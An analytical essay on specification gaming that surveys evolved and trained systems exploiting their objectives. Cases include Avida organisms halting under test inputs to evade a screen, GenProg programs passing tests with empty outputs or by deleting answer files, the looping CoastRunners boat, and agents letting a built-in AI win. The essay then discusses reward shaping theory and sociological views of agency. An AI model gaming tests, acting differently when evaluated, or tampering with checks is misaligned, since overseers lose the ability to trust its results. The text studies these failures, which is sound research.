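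He eventually noticed that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The screen deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents, so a mutant that didn't replicate at all passed. In the main population, where the inputs were different, it replicated normally and could be faster than its parent.

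In Ofria's earlier account to the science magazine Discover (2005), the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. The two accounts differ on what the organisms switched off, but in both, fast replicators appeared slow when tested.

Selection could have produced this in two steps. Suppose a mutation makes an organism halt when it receives the test inputs. The organism passes the screen, and the mutation does it no harm in the main population, where those inputs don't appear. Some of its descendants then acquire a second mutation that speeds up their replication. The screen would delete such mutants in any other family, but these halt during the test, so they survive and spread, carrying the halting response with them. This sequence is a reconstruction, but it would explain why replication rates stayed flat for a while before rising.

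The screen deletes mutants that replicate faster than their parents in the test, while competition in the main population favours organisms that replicate faster there. Together they favour any inherited trait that speeds up replication in the population without speeding it up in the test, such as responding differently to the two sets of inputs.

This looks like deception because the screening test produces a misleading measurement and the organism's descendants benefit. Ofria summed up the organisms' behaviour to Discover as "Let's play dead". A program that halts on certain inputs is enough to explain it, even if the program doesn't represent Ofria, the purpose of the test, or the false impression it gives. Whether such an organism has goals of any kind is a separate question. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar result with robots that evolved to find food and avoid poison. When some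 of them came to treat a blue light as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to shine blue lights at the poison.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as those in the main population, so that organisms could no longer recognize the test by its fixed inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

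A simplified calculation shows why this worked. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p, and that doing the task every time would give it an advantage b. It passes the test if it happens not to perform the task there, which has probability 1 − p. If it passes, its average advantage in the main population is p · b. Before the test, its expected advantage is therefore

p · (1 − p) · b

A mutant that performs the task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it gets half the full advantage. On average it gets a quarter of the full advantage, whereas a mutant that always performs the task never passes and one that never performs it gains nothing by passing. This calculation ignores later mutations, but it shows that the strategy doesn't require an organism to distinguish the test from the main population. The strategy works because the system judges each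 new mutant on a single trial.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This closed both loopholes because the system acted on W directly instead of relying on a trial in a separate environment, so a low T no longer protected an organism.

### Tests that accept the wrong answer

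GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty software. A programmer supplies tests, and the more of them a modified program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. GenProg produced a version that passed the tests by always returning an empty list.

The tests checked only whether the output was in order, meaning that no number was followed by a smaller one. An empty list contains no numbers, so it passed. A program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would have passed too. To prevent this, the tests would also have had to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. No human programmer would have tried to pass by returning an empty list, which may be why nobody had written that check.

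In another experiment, researchers scored programs on how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files. With no correct output to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and others.

These peers' scores are an extreme case of a score that the candidate's own code doesn't account for. The peers had done nothing unusual, and examining their code would have revealed only faulty programs. The deletion also doesn't seem to have built up gradually through selection, as the twitching of Sims's swimmers could have. A single random variant was enough to delete the files, and once they were gone, every program got the same score, so selection didn't favour the one that had deleted them. The researchers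 could prevent this by treating a missing file as a failure, or by running the candidates without permission to delete files.

In another GenProg project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate program could use, to stop programs from running endlessly. GenProg then produced programs that slept indefinitely. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs never reached the limit, though a limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

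There is better evidence about program repair than these stories. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the repairs that researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Most of these repairs gave wrong outputs on the tests meant to validate them, and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation software. The overwhelming majority were not correct repairs. They may not all have been as strange as the empty list, but the result shows that programs that passed the tests often didn't work.

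A pattern in a test can undermine it as much as a missing check can. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The networks received a reward or punishment after eating an object. The researchers changed which objects were edible every generation so that evolution could not build in the answers. Lehman and colleagues report that some high-scoring networks still had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input.

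The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing its response each time, without identifying any of the objects. This strategy is always right in strict alternation, but in a random order with equal numbers of each kind it is right about half the time, no better than guessing. Randomising the order solved the problem without any change to the networks, the learning rule or the rewards.

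### A move that crashed the opponent

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote programs that searched possible moves, but one entry used an evolved neural network. Its output units could produce a very wide range of numbers, so it could pick squares extremely far from those already played.

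Lehman and colleagues report that the network evolved to play on a distant square right away and won many games by doing so. Its opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. Under the tournament's rules, they forfeited the match.

Suppose a program stores every square of the board, and the distant move is a million squares across and a million squares up. A board large enough to include that move has a trillion squares. At one byte per square, it takes up a terabyte of memory, far more than a student's computer had in 1997.

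No single part of the setup was clearly at fault. The student could have limited the network's output to nearby squares. Miikkulainen could have restricted how far away players could move, or replayed games that ended in a crash. Any of these changes would have removed the exploit, and so would a different way of storing the board. An opponent that stored the board as a list of occupied squares could have added one entry for the distant move and kept playing, and the network would have wasted a turn.

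## Why did the boat circle the lagoon instead of finishing the race?

The boat circled because the learning algorithm trained it to earn points, and circling earned more points than racing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case, probably the best-known exploit in reinforcement learning, in the OpenAI blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

The boat comes from CoastRunners, a computer racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with racing well, so it used the score as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms.

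The trained agent went to an isolated lagoon and kept turning in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. Clark and Amodei write that completing the course normally can't produce a score that high.

The post doesn't name the learning algorithm. It also doesn't give the number of training runs, so we can't tell how many ended in the lagoon. Nor does it say how many people played for the comparison, or how good they were.

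CoastRunners ran in Universe, OpenAI's software for training agents on ordinary computer programs. *Universe* (2016) explains that an agent received the pixels on the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. For many browser games, a separate neural network read the score off the screen and passed it to the agent as the reward. If CoastRunners worked like this, the score was the agent's only feedback on how well it was racing.

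### Racing against looping

Looping can score more than finishing the race. In this invented example, the numbers are chosen to put looping 20 per cent ahead. Each target is worth 100 points, finishing earns a bonus of 1,000, and a game lasts 100 seconds. A boat that races hits 40 targets and crosses the line just in time. A boat that loops takes 10 seconds to reach the lagoon, hitting 6 targets on the way. It then spends the remaining 90 seconds circling, and hits 3 targets in each 5-second circle.

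Racing: 40 × 100 + 1,000 = 5,000

Looping: 6 × 100 + 18 × 3 × 100 = 6,000

If the targets stayed down once a boat hit them, the racing boat's total wouldn't change, because it passes each target only once. The looping boat would get 600 points on the way and 300 for its first circle, but no points for any circle after that.

| | Racing | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reappear | 5,000 | 6,000 |
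| Targets stay down | 5,000 | 900 |

The learner has the same algorithm and network in both rows, and a target is worth the same number of points. But an algorithm that reliably found the higher-scoring of these two policies would produce a looping boat in the first game and a racing boat in the second. OpenAI didn't report trying this comparison. Dharna and colleagues similarly guess that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the track had lacked a lagoon or had a slightly different layout of targets.

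Raising the finishing bonus above 2,000 points would also work in this example, but that threshold depends on the time limit. If the game continued until the boat crossed the line, a looping boat would keep collecting 60 points a second and overtake even a 10,000-point finishing bonus in about four minutes.

The layout of the targets explains why looping scored well, but it only partly explains why the boat looped. Human players face the same lagoon and the same scoring, and Clark and Amodei expect the vast majority of them to try to finish the race. People already know what a race is when they start playing. Clark and Amodei suggest three ways to give the learner some of that knowledge: it could imitate human players, people could rate its games, or it could train on many similar games and learn that finishing usually matters. They don't report testing any of these on the boat, and they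 point out that the last could also go wrong, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries only a small penalty might conclude that leaving the road is never a big deal.

Dharna and colleagues write that people can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind, while algorithms simply try to maximise their score. Their claim about algorithms goes beyond the evidence. As Turner's argument about reward suggests, the boat's policy may have represented only where the next target was.

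### The bicycle that rode in circles

Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards on the way to a goal. It had already produced a vehicle that went in circles eighteen years before the boat.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

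Suppose the agent gets one point for each metre closer it gets to the goal and loses none for moving away. (The actual bonus may have used a different formula.) If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres and the goal is outside the circle, the far side is 40 metres further from the goal than the near side. So on every lap the bicycle earns 40 points as it approaches the goal and loses none as it retreats. If the goal were 1,000 metres away, riding straight there would earn 1,000 points and end the ride. Circling would earn as much in 25 laps and could then continue.

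The obvious fix is to subtract a point for each metre the boat retreats. Every lap then earns 40 − 40 = 0, as does any other route that ends where it began.

### Which bonuses are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Their safe bonuses have the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. The function Φ, called the potential, gives every situation a number. It works like height on a hillside, with the learner gaining reward for going up and losing it for coming down. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1, and the learner multiplies a reward by γ for every step it has to wait for it.

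The theorem is that adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designers choose. To see why, take a run through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the bonuses, discounting each one for its delay:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the two end terms remain. The first remaining term is zero if designers set the potential of the final situation to zero. It also approaches zero if the run goes on forever, γ is less than 1 and the potential stays within limits. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. All policies gain or lose this same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal.

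Around a closed loop without discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses cancel completely. For a loop through three situations,

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

With discounting, the sum around a loop of n steps is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which can be positive. For a bicycle 10 metres from its goal, with Φ(s₀) = −10 and γ = 0.99, a loop of four steps earns about 0.39 points. Later laps count for less and less, so an endless series of them adds up to 10 points. Riding to the goal, where the potential is zero, also earns 10, so looping has no advantage over the route the designers wanted.

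Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designers know more about the environment, any bonus that doesn't have this form may change which policy is best. Whether such a bonus is harmful depends on the environment, so a designer who hasn't checked for loops has no guarantee that it is safe.

The boat's reappearing targets fail the test. In the worked example, the boat could circle the lagoon once and return to the same spot with the same three targets standing and 300 more points, whereas a potential-based bonus would have to cancel out over that loop. If the targets stayed down once hit, the boat could never return to the same situation, so it could no longer gain points by looping. But it would still keep its points at the end of the game, so a boat that made detours to hit every target and came last could outscore the winner.

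The targets may not have been a shaping reward at all. Shaping supplements a reward for the real task, and the theorem guarantees only that the policy that was best under that reward stays best. Clark and Amodei mention no points for finishing. If there were none, the targets had no reward to supplement, and finishing the race was a goal only for the people watching.

A correct bonus can't fix an incorrect reward, either. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor set the reward by counting the squares that didn't look dirty, so the robot could increase its reward by taking dirt to a bin or by covering it with a rug. Osei added potential-based bonuses to guide the robot towards the dirt and the bin, but the trained robot covered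 two squares and took no dirt to the bin. Covering dirt was already a good policy under the sensor's reward, and the theorem guarantees that potential-based bonuses don't change which policies are good.

Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt or still holding some at the end, and mixed demonstrations of proper cleaning into the training. The new agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei describes the gaming as eliminated, but according to the paper, the agent was still holding a third piece when the test ended. The penalty was meant to prevent this too, although the agent may have run out of time.

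The theorem also does not establish how fast a learner will find the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of a potential-based bonus depends on the learner's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that shifting the whole potential up or down can make the bonus work better. According to Klassen, an ideal potential would equal the total reward that the best policy could still earn from each situation. A designer who already knew those totals would have little need for the learner.

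### Other rewards that never ran out

Evolutionary algorithms can also find loops that score points. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played a game with each one, and moved the network's weights towards a weighted average of the 50 best.

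One of the games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies chase it. One evolved player collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The player lost a life by jumping, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could do the same thing again.

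This loop depended on a choice by the researchers as well as a quirk of the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each training game continue after the player died because they wanted to allow strategies that spanned several lives. If they had ended the game at the first death, jumping off the edge would have been a bad move.

The StarCraft II agents were in a similar loop when they let enemy shields recover so that they could damage the shields again. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presented the benchmark, in which a separate agent controls each soldier in a small battle. The default reward counts damage, kills and victory. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the bonuses as 10 points for a kill and 200 for a win.

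Those bonuses don't remove the incentive to farm shields. If an enemy's shield absorbs 50 points of damage, killing the enemy earns 10 points but ends the farming, while letting the shield recover makes another 50 points available. A team can farm first and still collect the 200 points for winning later. Only the time limit, after which the game counts as a defeat, forces it to stop.

Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched this exploit, but some of the loophole seems to have survived. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight alternative to the benchmark, explains that the original scales its rewards so that the total should be at most 20, but can go higher because health and shields regenerate. Agents can therefore still earn some reward from a recovered shield, though this doesn't show that they still delay winning to get it.

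OpenAI's boat race benchmark used the score both to train the agent and to judge it. Samvelyan and colleagues train agents on the reward but judge them mainly by the percentage of battles they win. A team that farmed shields until time ran out would have a high reward but a poor win rate, and anyone comparing the two would notice the problem.

Peter Whidden's Pokémon agent found an endless source of reward without having to repeat itself. Pokémon Red is a long adventure game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything important. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. His program compared each screen with a collection of shrunken screenshots. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

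This worked well at first, and the agent soon left the starting room. Then it got stuck in a part of the first town with animated flowers, moving water and people walking about. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that the combinations of these moving parts kept producing screens that counted as new. For example, six moving parts with four possible appearances each would give 4⁶ = 4,096 different screens without the agent going anywhere.

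Whidden raised the threshold for novelty so that small differences no longer counted, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap depended on the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that observed individual pixels. They doubt that changing what the agent observed would solve the problem permanently, because an agent that recognised flowers as flowers might get stuck on some other source of novelty.

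### Faults in the game, and a victory by someone else

The other Q*bert exploit produced a much higher score. The player completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the second level, for a reason Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't identify. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. A rival evolution strategy, given the same computing time, averaged 12,775 points in its best run.

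Even the player that found this bug couldn't use it reliably. The researchers tested it 30 times, changing only how long it waited before its first move, and it scored low in 22 of those games. Its average was still about 263,000, while their two other Q*bert training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. The bug was available to every player, but exploiting it depended on luck in the search and then on the first moments of the game.

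Chrabaszcz and colleagues counted the points without repairing anything and presented the "unprecedented" scores as an achievement of the method. As with the flipped Lego block, that is reasonable in a test of learning algorithms, though an average of 263,000 is a very poor measure of how well the network plays Q*bert.

In StarCraft, the win rate also failed to reveal one exploit. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about experiments without reward shaping in which rewards were rising and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took control and won battles for them.

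Nothing was wrong with the reward here. The published benchmark offers an unshaped version that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. That is as close to the designers' aim as a score could be, and no theorem about bonuses could have helped. The designers' mistake was to assume that a winning team's agents had done the fighting. The win rate wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because the wins were real. The researchers found it by watching the agents, as Krčah did with his upside-down jumpers.

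They fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. The benchmark also prevents the agents' soldiers from automatically returning fire, as idle soldiers do in the ordinary game. Samvelyan and colleagues say this is meant to make agents discover tactics for themselves. Dharna and colleagues say the agents left the field after the designers had patched the shields, but Foerster places their exit in the first experiments, so the order is uncertain.

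Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying hidden, the seekers earned them for finding the hiders, and the hiders got a head start. The first version of the playground had no edges, and the hiders learned to always win by grabbing a wall and running backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers.

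Baker's team enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going outside it. The agents then developed the sort of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked the entrances to their rooms with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But the enclosure also made a new exploit possible. Hiders could push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to force it through the wall and out of the playground, where the seekers couldn't get it.

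The seekers eventually learned to surf on boxes. They moved a box next to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. A real person can't drive a box across a room while standing on it, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. They could therefore move as if walking and carry the box along, creating momentum from nothing as the paddles of Sims's creatures had.

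Dharna and colleagues report a fix for running away but none for surfing, and it's less obvious that surfing needed one. The boat never finished its race and the Pokémon agent wasn't exploring, but the surfing seekers did find the hiders, which was what the reward was for. Surfing counts as specification gaming only because the researchers also wanted strategies that a person might try in a real game of hide-and-seek.

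## What do actor-network theory and situated action say about who acts?

Actor-network theory and situated action, two traditions in social research, give reasons not to pick a single culprit in the story of the boat. People who tell it usually say either that the boat cheated or that OpenAI rewarded the wrong thing. Actor-network theory came out of studies of scientists and engineers at work, and its best-known authors are Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law. Situated action is the idea of Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who arrived at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1979 and studied how people cope with a photocopier. Most of the main texts are older than the boat, so applying their ideas to it or to Sims's creatures is a reconstruction, not something their authors did.

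The philosopher Philip Brey (2005) distinguishes three views of what artefacts do. Realists think artefacts have properties of their own and that agency can be one of them. Social constructivists think people attribute these properties, so any agency an artefact seems to have comes from how people interpret it and behave towards it. Actor-network theorists reject the distinction between the social and the technical that the other two views assume.

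### Anything that makes a difference

Latour argues in *Reassembling the Social* (2005) that anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor. His test is to compare the same activity with and without the thing. Hitting a nail with a hammer differs from hitting it without one, so the hammer is an actor. Timaite and Castelle quote his complaint in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that if only "'intentional', 'meaningful' humans" can act, it is hard to see how a hammer, a door closer or a cat could.

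Latour argued that a thing can affect an action without fully causing it, by allowing it, encouraging it or getting in its way. He didn't mean that the hammer wants anything or drives nails by itself. By his test, the computers whose signals Layzell's evolved radios picked up were actors too.

Latour and Callon often preferred the word "actant" to "actor" because it sounds less human. Lezaun (2017), in *Actor-Network Theory*, quotes Madeleine Akrich and Latour's definition of an actant as "whatever acts or shifts actions". They define its action by how it performs in trials, so on this view nobody can list a thing's abilities before testing it. Thompson worked in much the same way when he held the cells of his tone detector constant to find out which ones mattered, though he did not have this theory in mind.

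Designers also build expectations about people into the things they make, which Akrich calls a script. Her main example, in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), is a solar lighting kit that French designers developed for poorer countries. They gave it non-standard plugs and fixed-length wires so that users couldn't connect it wrongly. These features also kept people from putting the lamp where they wanted or buying spare parts locally. A script is only a prediction, and Akrich studies objects by comparing the users their designers imagined with the actual users.

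Callon's study of scallops, which Lezaun calls the classic formulation of the theory in the 1980s, goes further. A few marine biologists wanted to introduce scallop farming on the coast of Brittany. They needed fishermen and colleagues to cooperate, and they needed scallop larvae to attach themselves to collectors in the water, where currents and parasites could interfere. Callon describes all of this as negotiation. Lezaun explains that, in this theory, such words don't imply that larvae think as people do.

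Callon and Law saw the ability to act as an effect of a network of people and things, not something any single member has on its own. In 1992, Law wrote that without his computer, colleagues, books and telephone, he wouldn't be a sociologist who writes papers. *Orientations*, an essay that draws on Latour and Law, concludes that this approach makes intention irrelevant for both people and machines.

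In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour wrote that purposeful action belongs to institutions and apparatuses, not to objects or humans. Comparing what happens with and without an object can't establish that. Taking away Law's telephone might stop him from arranging a meeting, but it wouldn't show that his wish to arrange one belonged partly to the telephone.

### Acting without a plan

Cognitive scientists in the 1980s commonly explained an action by the plan behind it, and AI researchers built machines on the same model. Suchman (1985) questioned this view in *Plans and Situated Actions*, which begins with two navigators. The European charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk (now Chuuk, in Micronesia) has a destination but no charted course. He can't describe his route, but he can point to his destination at any moment, and he steers by the wind, the waves,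 the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat.

Suchman argues that all action is like the second navigator's, including the European's. Plans are vague because nobody can foresee every circumstance, and she compares them to maps, which help a traveller who can also look at the ground. She calls her account situated action because an action's course depends in essential ways on its circumstances. Sometimes people don't know what they want until they find it, and only then describe it as the goal they had all along. Suchman concludes that we never definitively determine the intent behind an action, although people easily attribute intentions to each other in daily life.

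She describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that shows how readily people do this. Students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone in another room who they thought was a counsellor. The answers were random, but the students still found advice in them. When one answer contradicted another, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose.

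Suchman uses this result to explain why people saw intelligence in DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a therapist. The result is also a good reason to distrust talk of cheating in stories about evolved creatures. But it doesn't show that people are always wrong to see intelligence or cheating. If a real counsellor had given considered answers, the same students would have found real advice in them.

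Suchman's own evidence comes from videotapes of people, including eminent computer scientists, trying to operate a large photocopier with help from a prototype expert system. Her colleagues had built goals and plans into the system, which was supposed to coach users like an expert, but it could register only actions that changed the machine's state. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman describes a radical asymmetry between a user who can draw on the whole situation and a machine that has access to very little of it.

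A similar gap separated the learner controlling the boat from the people watching it. The pixels it received may have shown the flames as clearly as they did to a person, but only the people could tell that a burning boat going the wrong way was losing a race.

By 2007, Suchman had turned from the question of whether machines and people are alike to how a machine comes to look like an agent, and what follows when it does. *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), which she wrote with Jutta Weber, applies this approach to weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Suchman and Weber see autonomy as an effect of how people talk about machines and of the practices that join people to machines or set them apart. They reject the idea that it is "an intrinsic capacity of an entity" (quoted in Timaite and Castelle).

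Someone who holds this position can still ask what a particular machine can do. In the same year, Suchman prepared a briefing for international talks on autonomous weapons, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*. In it, she takes autonomy to mean self-directed action and asks what the need for situational awareness implies for humans, machines and combinations of the two. A weapon system either has enough awareness to tell a soldier from a civilian or it doesn't, however much that ability depends on the people and equipment around it.

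### The dispute over symmetry

Suchman and the actor-network theorists agree that the ability to act isn't located inside an individual, but they disagree about how much it matters that some participants are human.

Actor-network theorists use the same vocabulary for people and things, and they don't decide in advance which of them can act. They call this symmetry, a word they took from the sociology of scientific knowledge. David Bloor had used it there to mean that the same sorts of causes should explain true beliefs and false ones. His version still centres on people, because people are the ones who hold beliefs.

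In 1992 two sociologists of that older school, Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, attacked the newer kind of symmetry. Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, presents their objection as a dilemma. A sociologist writing about what scallops do can treat it as something scientists say about scallops, but then the scientists are doing the acting and the sociologist is back to studying people. The sociologist can instead take seriously what the scallops themselves do, but scientists have the instruments for finding that out, so the sociologist can only repeat their findings. Lezaun writes that Collins and Yearley thought the outcome was "a prosaic view of science and technology".

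Callon and Latour replied that there are more than two options. Pickering, who isn't confident he has understood them, thinks their answer comes from semiotics, the study of signs. In a text, a thing can begin as somebody's claim and end up as a fact, or the reverse, and humans and non-humans can trade places. An analyst can follow these changes without first deciding what is real. Callon and Latour added that they wanted to explain society itself, and they counted things among its major components. They had never been interested in giving social explanations.

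The semiotic reply suits a history of science better than it suits a simulator bug. Someone who read the exploit stories this way would find creatures that cheat and algorithms that get round the rules, because people described them that way, but not whether Euler's method adds energy to a twitching limb. That takes mathematics, so we depend on technical experts, as Collins and Yearley said we would. The dependence seems harmless here. Collins and Yearley were defending sociology's independence from the scientists it studies, but someone who just wants to know why a swimmer went so fast has no reason to avoid an engineer's explanation.

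Pickering sees the semiotic reply as a retreat, since he was drawn to actor-network theory by its attention to what instruments and substances do. He accepts that they act, but he holds that people differ from them in one way. People construct goals that refer to "presently nonexistent future states" and then try to bring those states about. He sees no reason to suppose that televisions or DNA molecules do the same.

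His example is the bubble chamber, a particle detector that Donald Glaser invented in the early 1950s. Physicists were short of data on the so-called strange particles, and Glaser reasoned that a denser detector would catch more of them. After several failures, he got tracks to appear in a superheated liquid. He then wanted to use the chamber to study cosmic rays, which arrive at unpredictable times, so he needed a signal to trigger it when a particle passed through. Every arrangement he tried failed, and he worked out that the tracks vanished before the chamber could expand. He gave up on cosmic rays and took the chamber to a particle accelerator, where particles arrive at known times.

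Pickering calls the failures resistance and Glaser's responses accommodation. Glaser changed his goals as well as his apparatus in response to the liquid, which had no goals of its own. Sims's repairs to his tests and his simulator fit the same pattern.

Whether the creatures also had goals is a separate question. Pickering denies goals to things only because he sees no reason to ascribe them, and there might be a reason to ascribe them to a trained policy, though not to a television.

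Suchman's objection to symmetry concerns responsibility more than intentions. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she credits actor-network theory with showing that human abilities depend on material arrangements. She describes a study of surgery in which Dawn Goodwin followed patients as they went under anaesthetic. The work of keeping the body alive passes in stages from the patient to a combination of staff, machines and routines, and afterwards passes back.

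But Suchman thinks it has become too easy to say that "humans and artefacts constitute each other" without specifying which participants do the work or who benefits. She borrows the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's argument that people draw the boundary between humans and machines through particular practices, and are responsible for the consequences of where they draw it.

### The ant on the beach

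Some cognitive scientists and roboticists also explained behaviour partly by the agent's surroundings. Herbert Simon, a founder of the planning approach that Suchman criticised, described an ant crossing a beach in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The ant's path over ridges and around pebbles looks complicated, but the complexity comes mostly from the beach, since the ant just deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Simon thought much the same was true of people.

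Simon's ant, however, has a rough sense of where home lies and can't foresee what is in the way, so it resembles the navigator from Truk, who also has a destination. The beach explains the bends in the ant's path but not why the path ends at the nest, since an ant from another nest would cross the same beach in a different direction.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simpler agents in *Vehicles* (1984). One type has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor receives more light than the right. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer.

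Braitenberg playfully described the first vehicle as a coward and the second as aggressive. He warned that people who see only the behaviour tend to imagine much more machinery than there is. But both vehicles face the same lamp, and their wiring determines which one hits it.

Rodney Brooks built real robots in a similar spirit. Timaite and Castelle recount that he was dissatisfied with robots such as Shakey, which needed a carefully engineered environment, and wanted machines that could cope with changing surroundings without symbolic reasoning. In one of his designs, a layer of simple circuits kept the robot from bumping into things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central model of the world, and Brooks thought that only an observer would attribute central control to it.

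Randall Beer put the relation between agent and environment into mathematics in 1995. Let a be the state of the agent and e the state of the environment. Each changes over time according to its own rule, with the other as an input:

da/dt = A(a, S(e))

de/dt = E(e, M(a))

S(e) is what the agent's sensors pick up from the environment, and M(a) is what its motors do to the environment. Because each equation contains the other's state, we can't work out the agent's behaviour from A or E alone. If we replace A with a different rule, the same environment will generally produce different behaviour.

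Experiments can show how much a behaviour depends on the network controlling a body and how much on feedback from that body. Beer and John Gallagher evolved small neural networks to move a simulated insect's leg. Some networks evolved with a sensor that reported the leg's angle, and they stopped producing a stepping rhythm when the researchers removed it. Networks that had evolved without the sensor generated the rhythm themselves. Both kinds walked, so someone watching the leg could easily have missed the difference.

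### Who gets the blame

Timaite and Castelle come closest to the constructivist view, one of Brey's three. They argue that agency is something people attribute to each other and sometimes to things, not a property that a machine can have more or less of. When people attribute agency fully, they hold the recipient answerable for what it does.

Their main evidence is six definitions of agents from AI research between 1993 and 1997. They compared each with a list from linguistic anthropology that has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers praise and blame, rights, and duties. All six definitions included control and composition. Five placed agency wholly in the individual and left out both anticipation and every form of accountability. The sixth,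 by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied systems of many agents, included anticipation and obligation.

The comparison shows how some influential researchers used a word. Timaite and Castelle chose the definitions as typical cases, not as a sample, and their claim that the field's notion of agency is incoherent depends on accountability being fundamental to the concept. A researcher who thinks of agency as the capacity to pursue goals could accept the whole comparison and reject the conclusion.

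They also cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff (2024) in which a chatbot seemed like an agent to some people and not to others. We'd expect this disagreement if agency were purely a matter of attribution, but it doesn't show that it is, because people also disagree about matters of fact, such as which mushrooms are poisonous.

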